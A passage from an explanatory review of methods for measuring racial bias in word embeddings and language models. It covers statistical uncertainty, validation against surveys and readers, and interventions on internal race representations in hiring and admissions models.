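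This is weaker evidence against racial bias than it may seem. The wide ranges show that the word lists are too short to settle the question, and their contents are doubtful, since they use "africa" and "america" to stand for people. The researchers did not reanalyse the test of Black and white names with pleasant words, which had given the most consistent results. Their model also does not account for attribute words that are close to every group. "Leader", for example, contributes nine distances, one to each race word, and these are not independent, so the true ranges are probably wider still.

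### Uncertainty in the vectors

A longer list doesn't help much if the vectors for its words are unreliable. A name that occurs 200 times gives the program far less information than one that occurs 200,000 times, but each gets a single vector, and the two vectors look equally precise. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticise WEAT's significance test for ignoring this difference in reliability.

Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, present a method called GloVe-V that estimates how precisely the data determine each vector. GloVe learns two vectors for every word, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as context. It chooses them so that

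wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is the weighted count of word j near word i, wᵢ and vⱼ are the two kinds of vector, and bᵢ and cⱼ are constants. If the researcher holds the context vectors and constants fixed, finding wᵢ becomes an ordinary weighted regression. Each context word is one observation and each number in wᵢ is one coefficient. The uncertainty of the coefficients then follows from the standard formula:

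Σᵢ = σᵢ² × [sum of f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ over the context words j]⁻¹

Here σᵢ² measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the counts, and f gives rare co-occurrences less weight. A rare word has few context words, so the sum in brackets is small and its inverse is large. To get an interval for a race score, the researcher draws many versions of each vector from this distribution and recalculates the score each time.

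Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to American texts from 1900 to 1999, using a measure adapted from Garg and colleagues. The measure compares how close Asian and white surnames lie to 20 words that portray people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". Researchers often drop rare surnames because their vectors are noisy, but using only the most frequent surnames here would have exaggerated the apparent bias against Asians, which was larger for more frequent surnames. Those surnames tend to belong to historical figures such as Gandhi and Mao, and the words near them partly reflect what people wrote about these individuals. GloVe-V let the researchers keep the rare surnames and include their greater uncertainty in the interval.

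When they calculated the score for each decade, they found no significant trend. They recommend running the same check on the historical trends that Garg and colleagues reported. Attitudes may still have changed, since the data for a single decade may be too sparse to reveal a change.

GloVe-V works only for GloVe and requires the original co-occurrence counts, which few published embeddings include. A word must also have more distinct context words than its vector has dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36% of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional ones. Its intervals describe random error around the fitted vector, so they would not correct a systematic shift of rare names toward unpleasant words.

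They also treat the collection of documents as fixed. A surname that appears hundreds of times in three articles about one politician could have a precise vector, yet a slightly different selection of articles might change it a lot. To detect that, the researcher has to resample the documents and retrain the embedding.

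## Whether the scores match human judgement and system behaviour

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A researcher can choose seed words carefully, allow for word frequency and put an interval around every score, and still not know whether the scores reflect racial associations. No instrument gives the true racial association of "lawyer", so researchers have compared the scores with evidence they trust more: people's beliefs, readers' impressions of a text, and the behaviour of systems that use the vectors.

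These comparisons can give different answers for the same word. Americans may think of golf as a white sport, while a newspaper that covers golf mainly through Tiger Woods uses the word in very different contexts. A score that matched the public's belief would then misdescribe the newspaper's usage. Neither result would show how a hiring program treats a résumé that lists golf as a hobby.

A measure needs to agree with the concept it is meant to measure, which psychologists call convergent validity. It also needs discriminant validity, which means agreeing less well with things it isn't meant to measure. A race direction whose scores follow wealth as closely as they follow race lacks discriminant validity, even if its convergent validity is high.

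### Ratings of 59 everyday words

Kozlowski and colleagues compared their directions with a survey of 398 people in the United States, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk in 2016 and 2017. Each person rated 59 items from 0 to 100 on race, class and gender. The items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names. In the averages released with *Geometry of Culture*, a higher race rating means a stronger association with African Americans. Opera averaged 18, jazz 64 and the name Tyrone 87.

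The researchers weighted the answers to match the American population by race, sex and education. Even so, only 6.5% of the sample, or about 26 people, were African American, so the race ratings mostly record what white Americans believed.

The table gives the correlation between the average ratings and the words' projections in three embeddings.

| Embedding | Race | Class | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
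| Google Books, word2vec | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Google News, word2vec | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Web pages, GloVe | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The correlations for class and gender vary moderately from row to row, but those for race range from weak to strong. The survey answers are the same in every row, so the difference must come from the embeddings and the seed words found in them. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that Google Books contains too much technical and scientific writing to carry many racial associations, and that converting the text to lower case left too few race pairs. The second explanation fits their results for class, where directions built from a single pair of words for wealth and poverty had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the survey, and adding pairs raised it.

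The figures are also imprecise because they are based on so few words. If the 58 words available in Google Books were a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.27 would run from about 0.01 to 0.49.

The researchers picked words that they expected to differ strongly on the three scales, so the words weren't a random sample. The 24 words that are names, music genres or sports account for 94% of the variance in the released race ratings, and the other 35 words account for only 6%. The correlation therefore depends mainly on whether a direction separates "Jamal" from "Connor" and "rap" from "opera", and very little on whether it puts "banker" and "nurse" in the right order.

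Kozlowski and colleagues checked each kind of word separately in the Google News embedding. They took every pair of words whose average ratings differed significantly and counted how often the projections put the two in the same order as the survey, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Kind of word | Correct order on race | Correct order on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 100% | 72.2% |
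| First names | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Sports | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Vehicles | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| Foods | 68.8% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 55.0% | 74.4% |
| Occupations | 51.5% | 93.6% |
| All 59 words | 69.1% | 84.8% |

The result for first names is the most encouraging. The seed words were colour and regional terms, not names, yet the resulting direction separated four typically Black names from four typically white ones almost perfectly. With eight names, a score of 94.7% can only mean that 18 of 19 pairs were correct. A direction that captured only colour would be unlikely to separate the names this well.

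The result for occupations is the most worrying, because bias audits score occupations most often. The accuracy of 51.5% is 17 correct pairs out of 33, about what guessing would give. The task was harder than for names, because the survey ratings for occupations cover a narrow range, from 33 for "banker" to 51 for "hairdresser". But an auditor who cites the correlation of 0.75 to support a finding about "lawyer" or "engineer" is still relying on evidence almost entirely from other kinds of word.

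### Could the direction be measuring class?

The same survey allows a test of discriminant validity. Respondents tended to rate the items they associated with African Americans as working class. Across the 59 released averages, the race and class ratings correlate at −0.43. Rap scored 84 on race and 24 on class, where 100 is very upper class, while opera scored 18 and 85.

If a race direction perfectly measured poverty and nothing else, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.43 with the race ratings. The actual correlation is much lower in Google Books (0.27) and almost the same in the GloVe embedding (0.44), so neither figure is evidence that the direction measures race rather than class. The correlation in Google News (0.75) is too high for class alone to explain.

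A researcher can separate the two with a partial correlation, which removes the part that class could account for:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation of the scores with the race ratings, r₂ their correlation with the class ratings, and r₃ the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If the GloVe scores had a correlation of −0.6 with class, which is an invented figure, the result would be

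(0.44 − 0.6 × 0.43) / √(0.64 × 0.82) = 0.25

so more than 40% of the apparent agreement on race would disappear. The released script prints only the three matching correlations, race with race, class with class and gender with gender. Adding the cross-comparisons would take a few lines of code.

There is even less evidence for older texts. Kozlowski and colleagues compared their embedding of 1950s books with ratings that other researchers had published in 1958. In those ratings, 30 college students scored 349 words on 20 scales, such as good–bad and kind–cruel. The correlation was positive on every scale and above 0.60 on six, but none of the scales was about race.

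### Why gender matches better than race

A larger comparison found the same gap between gender and race. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, studied words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "teenager" and "thug". They asked 247 Americans about 57 of these words on 17 dimensions, five of which concerned race. For these five, respondents estimated what percentage of, say, bullies were white, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern and Black.

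Joseph and Morgan then measured the same words in 12 public embeddings, using several lists of seed words and several formulas for turning vectors into scores. They also added three earlier surveys of beliefs about people. Across all combinations, the correlation between embedding scores and survey results averaged 0.32. The embeddings matched the surveys far better on gender than on race, and best on associations with institutions such as medicine and politics. Garg and colleagues had already found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

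The dimension mattered most, and the choice of formula made very little difference. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but nine of the 12 embeddings came first on at least one dimension. Joseph and Morgan conclude that researchers should worry less about how they measure a belief than about which belief they measure.

Their explanation is mostly statistical. The scores matched the survey much better on dimensions where the average answers varied widely between words, and the correlation between this spread and the quality of the match was 0.91. Respondents placed "mother" and "father" far apart on gender, but their estimates for race varied less. They thought every kind of person was more likely to be white than an even split of the five groups would imply. The highest estimate for Black was 47.3%, for "criminal".

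A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an embedding reproduces people's ratings exactly, apart from random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the ratings themselves have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

s / √(s² + 10²)

In the survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, the standard deviation of the race ratings was 32.46 for first names and 4.68 for clothing. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.96 for names and 0.42 for clothing, even though the embedding is equally accurate for both. A correlation can therefore be low because the race ratings differ little from item to item.

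The ranking of gender above race therefore depends partly on the words in the survey. Joseph and Morgan say that a list of strongly racialised words with no gender associations might well reverse it. But variation in the ratings can't be the whole explanation, because Kozlowski and colleagues got correlations from 0.27 to 0.75 with a single set of race ratings.

Joseph and Morgan also looked at individual words. For each one, they took the other words that respondents had clearly placed higher or lower and counted how many the embedding placed on the same side. The average was 74.9%. This figure is on the high side because, for each dimension, they used the combination of embedding, seeds and formula that correlated best with the survey, which an auditor without a survey can't do.

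Accuracy was almost perfect for words at the extremes and much less predictable in the middle. On the dimension for Black people, the embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" correctly against every other word. It did poorly on "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why. A race direction is thus most reliable for strong stereotypes that most people could identify without an embedding.

These comparisons are all between words in one embedding. They don't support comparisons between embeddings of different texts. Name frequency alone can distort those comparisons, as van Loon and colleagues found with tweets from American cities.

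### Two audits of South African news

Surveys of the American public are of limited use for auditing newspapers outside the US. *The news in black and white* (2025), from the University of Johannesburg, applies the method to South African news and checks the results against human ratings. The researchers trained word2vec on articles about COVID-19 vaccination from 76 news sources and found a consistent racial pattern in words about social and economic conditions. Results for health words were weaker and mixed, and the researchers think these results probably depend on the choice of articles.

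That caution is sensible because every article in the collection is about a vaccine, so words for illness appear in many contexts. A report on infection rates in a Black township would put "Black" near words for disease whatever the journalist's attitude. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have strengthened associations between "Black" and unhealthy terms.

A follow-up, *Tracing Bias to Its Sources*, used 27,140 vaccination articles. The researchers drew ten resamples of 3,900 articles, spread over 39 news outlets, and trained a separate embedding on each. The socioeconomic pattern appeared again and correlated strongly with the judgements of South Africans. This is good evidence that the pattern is stable, but the articles all cover the same subject and news period, so it doesn't show that the pattern would appear in reporting on sport or politics.

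According to a summary of the follow-up on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, the race direction came from pairs such as Black/white and African/European, and the stereotyped words included "township" at one end and "investor" at the other. Twenty-six South Africans rated 40 socioeconomic terms from 1 (Black) to 7 (white). Their ratings correlated with the embedding at 0.61, compared with 0.27 for health terms. A jobs site is a weak source for statistics, but the contrast fits the researchers' own description of their results.

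A correlation of 0.61 would be less impressive than it sounds if it came from two lists of words that researchers had chosen as opposite stereotypes. Suppose that knowing which list a word is on predicts its human rating with a correlation of 0.8 and its embedding score with a correlation of 0.76. Then, even if the people and the embedding disagree completely about the order of words within each list, the overall correlation will be

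0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61

The researcher would have confirmed that "township" and "investor" fall on opposite sides, but not that the scores can rank "township" against "grant". Reporting the correlation within each list would show whether they can. The name ratings in *Anchoring race* have a similar limitation, because African and European names also form two clearly separate groups.

The follow-up also compared outlets by giving each one its own vector and measuring how close it lay to the two sets of stereotyped words. Business and finance publications lay closest to the white stereotypes, while metropolitan and community newspapers and government media lay closest to the Black ones. Every outlet had meaningful associations with both, which the researchers take as a sign that the bias is present in South African news language in general.

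The difference between outlets can also be read in a less troubling way, as a difference in what they cover. A community newspaper whose readers live in townships has to write about townships, and a financial paper has to write about investors. Coverage of welfare payments can be hostile, sympathetic or useful to the people who receive them. The ratings can't show which kind an outlet published, because the raters judged words and not articles. Their answers show that South Africans associate "township" with Black people, which researchers could have learned without studying newspapers.

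### What readers find in a text

The natural way to check an audit of a text is to compare its scores with the judgements of people who have read the text. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* argues that researchers using embeddings for content analysis had skipped this step. The paper distinguishes predictive validity (agreement with events or attitudes outside the text) from semantic validity (agreement with what readers understand the text to mean). The survey comparisons above test predictive validity, as does Caliskan and colleagues' comparison with the Implicit Association Test.

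Predictive validity can be the wrong test. Some researchers use embeddings to argue that newspapers portray minorities in ways that no longer match reality. If they are right, the scores should disagree with outside statistics, so close agreement would count against their finding.

Asking readers is difficult because an embedding summarises a whole collection of texts. Nobody can read the 697,913 German news articles behind the study whose materials the experiment used, and the score doesn't divide into scores for single sentences. The experiment gets round this by working backwards, in three steps:

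1. Pick out sentences that probably link a group with a particular emotion.
2. Remove all other mentions of the group from the collection, insert the chosen sentences, and check that the embedding scores change as expected.
3. Give a shorter version of the same sentences to a large sample of people and ask how they portray the group.

The researchers prepared one set of sentences that implicitly linked Italians with fear, one that linked them with admiration and one that did neither. The earlier study had found that German news portrayed Italians in a fairly balanced way, so there were enough real sentences of each kind.

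They scored each package with a relative of WEAT. It takes the cosines between the German word for Italians and each emotion word, subtracts the average for fear from the average for admiration, and divides by the standard deviation of all the cosines. If the cosines are 0.3 and 0.2 with two admiration words and 0.1 and 0 with two fear words, the score is

(0.25 − 0.05) / 0.129 = 1.55

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that readers of the fear package would find the portrayal more negative and Italians more frightening than other readers would. They predicted the opposite for readers of the admiration package. Overall, readers' perceptions agreed with the embedding scores across the three packages.

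This is the most direct evidence that the associations in an embedding can correspond to something readers notice. It is stronger evidence for a score's direction than for its size, because this score, like WEAT's effect size, can be large even when the associations are tiny. The packages also gathered sentences chosen for their fearful associations onto a page, and reading them together is very different from meeting them scattered over years of news.

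Racial bias audits concern groups with strong existing stereotypes. The researchers avoided such groups because they expected readers to find sentences that contradicted the stereotype implausible, so applying the result to race assumes that it holds for these groups too. A reader who already associates Black people with crime may see that association in a neutral passage, or overlook a favourable one. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with Black and white people as the groups and comparing readers who held different views beforehand.

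### What a system does with the vectors

Developers usually audit an embedding to find out whether a program that uses it will treat people unfairly. A bias score can't settle this, because the program may not use the direction that the auditor measured.

Suppose a program scores a 100-word résumé by averaging the vectors of its words and multiplying the average by a set of weights. The embedding has only two dimensions, of which the first is the race direction and the second is related to work experience. The vectors for two first names, one typically Black and one typically white, differ by (0.5, 0.1). Swapping one name for the other changes the average by a hundredth of that, (0.005, 0.001). The table shows the effect on the score for two programs with different weights.

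| Program | Weights | Change in score | Change after removing the race direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | (10, 10) | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Both programs use the same embedding, so any bias score for the vectors is the same, but the name matters six times as much in program B as in program A. Removing the race direction narrows the gap between names in B but has no effect in A. A small gap remains in both because the names also differ along the dimension for work experience. Whether an applicant loses an interview because of this gap depends on how close they are to the cut-off.

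If a program learns its weights from the past decisions of a manager who rejected Black applicants, it can learn to reject them too. It can do this using any difference between the vectors for their names and those for other applicants' names, even if that difference reflects no stereotype. Conversely, a program trained on fair decisions may learn to ignore a strong stereotype in the vectors.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of English and Spanish models to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. They compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the models' errors for different groups and found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. They advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself. The same may be true of race, but the study doesn't establish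 this because it dealt mainly with gender.

The apparent success of removing a direction depends on which words are tested, so it is not a reliable guide to a system's behaviour either. After Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from their embedding, the remaining correlation with people's beliefs about gender was 0.05 for the occupations in their study. Joseph and Morgan repeated the check with their own list of words for people and got 0.4. A developer who tested only occupations would have thought the embedding was almost free of gender associations, but a program using it could still have picked them up from words like "bully" and "teenager".

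The direct test is to repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment with the program in place of the employers. This requires access to the program, which outside auditors often lack, and it covers only the task tested. But it measures the harm itself, and it also works on systems that don't use static embeddings.

### What an auditor can claim

Suppose an auditor trains an embedding on a newspaper and finds that "grant" lies toward the Black pole. What else the auditor can conclude from this depends on what other evidence the auditor has collected.

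| Evidence | What the auditor can claim | What would still be a guess |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | "Grant" is closer to these Black seed words than to these white ones | That the difference is about race and not class, place or frequency |
| Ratings from a survey | The scores order words of this kind much as the people surveyed do | That the newspaper conveys or causes those beliefs |
| Readers' judgements of passages | Readers of these passages notice the association | That people who read the newspaper every day notice it or change their views |
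| Matched inputs to a working system | The system treats people differently when only the name changes | That the embedding is the cause |

To test the guess in the last row, the auditor can retrain the system with different vectors, keep everything else the same, and see whether the gap between the names changes.

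## Race directions inside language models

With a language model, researchers can test whether vectors cause unequal treatment more quickly than by retraining the whole system. The model computes new vectors for every text, and if the model is open, a researcher can change one of them partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes.

### One word, many vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. In BERT, those tokens can be on either side, so "black" gets one vector in "black dress" and another in "black voters". Most newer models use only the tokens to the left, so "black" can have the same vector in both phrases, and the difference appears only at "dress" or "voters". The researcher therefore has to choose a position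 in the text as well as a layer. A 500-token résumé in a 48-layer model has 24,000 vectors. Many studies use the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its answer there.

The simplest way to find a direction is the centroid difference again:

g = average vector for prompts with Black names − average vector for prompts with white names

The prompts can be identical except for the name, unlike seed words in a static embedding, so job experience and everything else in the text cancels out. The remaining difference includes race and anything else the names convey.

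The wording of the prompts also determines what the direction captures. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. They took the vectors for "black" and "white" from prompts for matching the two words with others, such as "wallet" and "revolver". They then inserted these vectors, one layer at a time, into a question about whether a masked word refers to race or colour. In the version that Meta had trained to give safe and helpful answers, the probability of "color" rose by 0.19 more than that of "race", the same as for vectors from prompts explicitly about colour. With names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the probability of "race" rose by 0.35 more than that of "color". A direction built from "black" and "white" in the matching prompts would therefore mostly capture colour.

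### A race subspace in admissions decisions

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for representations of race in two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to invented applicants for 20 American universities or 40 jobs. Each university applicant had a name, a grade average, and a number of clubs and recommendation letters. The study used 100 names each for white, Black, Latino and Asian applicants. GPT-4 supplied the Asian names, which include none from South Asia.

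In the main admissions test, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. LLaMA hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with white names. Nguyen and Tan had looked for prompts that produced gaps like these, so the figures don't show how common such gaps are.

BiasScore compares a model's decisions on the same qualifications paired with a name from each of four groups. It counts "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, takes the standard deviation of the four decisions, averages this over all profiles and multiplies by 100. A profile contributes 0 to the average if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.54 for admissions means the name changed the decision for 27 to 31% of profiles. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so the acceptance rate matters too.

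To find the part of the vector responsible, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search:

1. Take two profiles, for example Scott with good grades and Deandre with poor ones.
2. Give Scott's profile Deandre's name and record the model's decision. This is the answer to reproduce.
3. Run the two original profiles. At one layer and token, replace the part of Scott's vector that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Deandre's.
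4. Adjust the subspace until the edited run gives the recorded answer as often as possible.

If P is the projection onto the subspace, the edited vector is

h′ = (h₁ − Ph₁) + Ph₂

where h₁ is Scott's vector and h₂ is Deandre's. On new pairs of profiles, the edit reproduced the effect of changing the name 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring, where guessing would give about 50%. Both results came from the last token, at layers 10 and 12 of Gemma's 18. LLaMA's best accuracy was in the low seventies.

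The resulting subspace is much larger than a single axis. It has 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA, although the centroids of four groups span at most three. The search is also trained on changes of name, so the subspace can include perceived class, age or anything else about a name that affects the decision.

Nguyen and Tan then tried two ways of removing its influence. Race averaging gives every applicant the same average values inside the subspace. Race projection sets those values to zero. The table compares both methods with prompt instructions and two controls on Gemma's admissions decisions.

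| Change | BiasScore | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.60 | 30% |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 42% |
| Instruction that it is "very important" to ignore demographics | 5.49 | 4% |
| Instruction to disregard affirmative action | 0.00 | 0% |
| Race averaging | 5.75 | 60% |
| Race projection | 2.60 | 63% |
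| Averaging the whole vector | 11.94 | 55% |
| Projecting out a random subspace of 500 dimensions | 0.00 | 0% |

The instructions either increased Gemma's bias or made it reject nearly everyone, and most of them made LLaMA accept nearly everyone. Race averaging cut Gemma's bias by 58% and race projection cut it by 81%, while acceptances rose only modestly. For hiring, averaging reduced the score from 8.55 to 5.31, but projection made Gemma reject every applicant. Setting a quarter of the dimensions to zero can produce vectors unlike any the model normally handles, which would explain why the random projection also made Gemma reject every applicant.

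Averaging worked less well on LLaMA. It lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but reversed the order of the white and Asian applicants. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84, as acceptances rose from 50% to 85% for white names and fell from 83% to 20% for Asian names.

### Moving the subspace to a new setting

If the subspace were Gemma's general representation of race, it should also work on other prompts. Nguyen and Tan took the subspace from admissions and applied race averaging in three new settings.

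| New setting | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 |
| Admissions, with race stated and no name | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 |

They count only the first as a success, and even in that case a random projection lowered the score to 3.95 and changed acceptance similarly. With the bulleted list, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated race, averaging the whole vector worked about as well as averaging the subspace.

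The bias also reversed in the last setting, where the prompt stated the applicant's race. Gemma had favoured white names, but here it accepted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black ones. Transfer could also depend on which setting the subspace came from. A subspace from bulleted lists did reduce bias in ordinary sentences, from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in acceptance.

### One direction per layer

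In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with far fewer dimensions. They took 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to signal race and gender. With a short prompt and an instruction against bias, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview recommendations. After they added the company's name, a description of its culture from Meta's careers page and the job's location, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the racial gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the gender gaps favoured women.

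For each layer of the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of invented decisions, such as loan applications. They subtracted one group's average vector from the other's, divided each number by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1. They then moved every token's vector v to the midpoint between the groups along each direction u:

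v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint's projection. The racial gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. This also worked when the résumés had no names and suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni network, with historically Black colleges such as Howard set against mostly white ones such as Georgetown. The directions came from prompts that didn't use colleges as a cue, so they captured something that names and colleges share.

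The table shows the edit's side effects on general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU test, and on average acceptance rates in the more realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
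| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. The largest racial gap they report for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, and closing it by raising the lower group would lift the average by only 7.5. Setting the projections to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

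The reason for the better transfer is unclear because the two studies differ in many ways. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer and token, and aimed for a midpoint. They also compared only Black and white candidates, so their single direction did not have to cover a third group.

### Why an edit can work in one place only

An edit reduces bias if it removes the part of a vector through which the name affects the decision, even if it leaves other information about race in place. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the model accepts an applicant if the second is high enough. Changing a white name to a Black one shifts the vector by (0.6, −0.8), which lowers the second number by 0.8. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) removes the whole shift, so changing the name no longer affects the decision.

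In another prompt format, the same change of name might shift the vector by (0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the first shift. The edit would then leave the gap unchanged, at 0.6 in favour of the Black name. In the first format, the edit also reduces the gain for a better-qualified applicant, whose vector differs by (0, 1), from 1 to 0.36, because qualifications and race overlap along the removed direction.

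Removing the direction (0, 1) would close the gap in both formats, but only because every applicant would then get the same decision. A low bias score is therefore meaningful only if the model's decisions still separate strong applicants from weak ones.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a similar limit with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. In Gemma 2, one feature responded to "African American" in hospital notes, but also to cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. When the researchers asked the smaller version of Gemma 2 to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But when the models assessed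 real patient notes, switching off all the race features changed their yes-or-no scores by less than 3%.

Strengthening the "Black" feature made the model judge more patients likely to become belligerent. The share rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version of the model and by 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients had almost no effect in the smaller version and raised the share by 9 points in the larger one. The "Black" feature can therefore change the model's decisions, but this isn't a clean test of race, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and strengthening it may directly introduce the idea of violence.

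In some tasks, making race more prominent reduces bias. Sun and colleagues replaced the vectors for "black" and "white" in their matching prompts with vectors from the phrase "Race: black and white". In the smaller Llama 3 model, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word fell from 97% to 71%, where 50% would be neutral. The change worked best in the early layers. The researchers suggest that representing the words as racial terms activates the model's training against prejudiced answers. If so, removing a race direction from those prompts could make the answers worse.

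### Race vectors behind equal decisions

A model can also treat two groups equally while its vectors for them differ. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a typically Black or white name. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% with white names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. With so few differing decisions, the data are compatible with a gap of up to about three quarters of a percentage point in favour of white names.

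They averaged the differences between the paired vectors at each layer to get a race vector. Its length grew from almost 0 to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, which they interpret as the model amplifying the racial signal. But the race vector was about 1% as long as a typical full vector at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it seems to have grown mostly because all the vectors did.

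To test whether the race vector could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it while the model processed applications. Adding it at 40 times its natural size between layers 18 and 24 turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white names into denials. Subtracting it from applications with Black names hardly ever turned denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5, another open model, the edits mainly changed decisions on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1, the edits disrupted the model's answers too much to give a reliable result.

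A vector 40 times its natural size is about 40% as large as the one it modifies, far beyond anything a change of name produces. The experiment shows how the model can respond to a strong push, but the equal approval rates are better evidence of how it treats ordinary applications. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names within one racial group. These changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

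Sparse autoencoders didn't identify any race feature in the same model. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it. Such features are easier to find in older text classifiers. *UNMASK* (2026) identified features for racial and ethnic identifiers in BERT and RoBERTa models that classify online comments, and found that these features shifted the predicted probabilities by about 48 percentage points.

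Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built a direction for competence instead of race. They subtracted the average vector for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts, then added statements such as "I'm Black" to work-related questions. The user's position along the direction varied with the stated race, while the reading level of the answers hardly changed. But the pattern differed between models, and they describe the differences by race as not significant in a caption. The direction clearly affects decisions, since subtracting it reduced Llama-3 8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%.

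These experiments need access to a model's internal vectors, so they all use open models, which date from 2025 or earlier. They can't show whether the same directions exist in the closed models that companies now sell.

### Text embeddings that rank résumés

Some language models produce a single vector for a whole document. Search engines and recruitment software use these text embeddings to rank documents, for example by the cosine between each résumé's vector and the job description's. An auditor can change the name on a résumé and see whether its rank changes, without first finding a race direction.

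In an early audit of this kind, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that such models favoured white-associated names in most comparisons. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that rankings were sensitive to the race and gender that a résumé suggested, but changes unrelated to demographics could affect them about as much. A ten-place drop after a name change is therefore weak evidence of racial bias unless name changes within the same racial group move the résumé less. A consistent drop for Black names across many résumés would be much stronger evidence. A model that reacts erratically to small changes can still harm the applicants it ranks, even if it is not racially biased.

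Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the 2024 data and reviewed how researchers measure fairness in hiring tools. They found that three quarters of the results they reviewed included no estimate of variability. This matters under the American rule of thumb that a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an audit estimates this ratio at 85%, and the ratio varies between uses following a normal distribution. It falls below 80% in 16% of uses if the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and in 31% if the standard deviation is 10 points.

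### Predicting categories instead of drawing an axis

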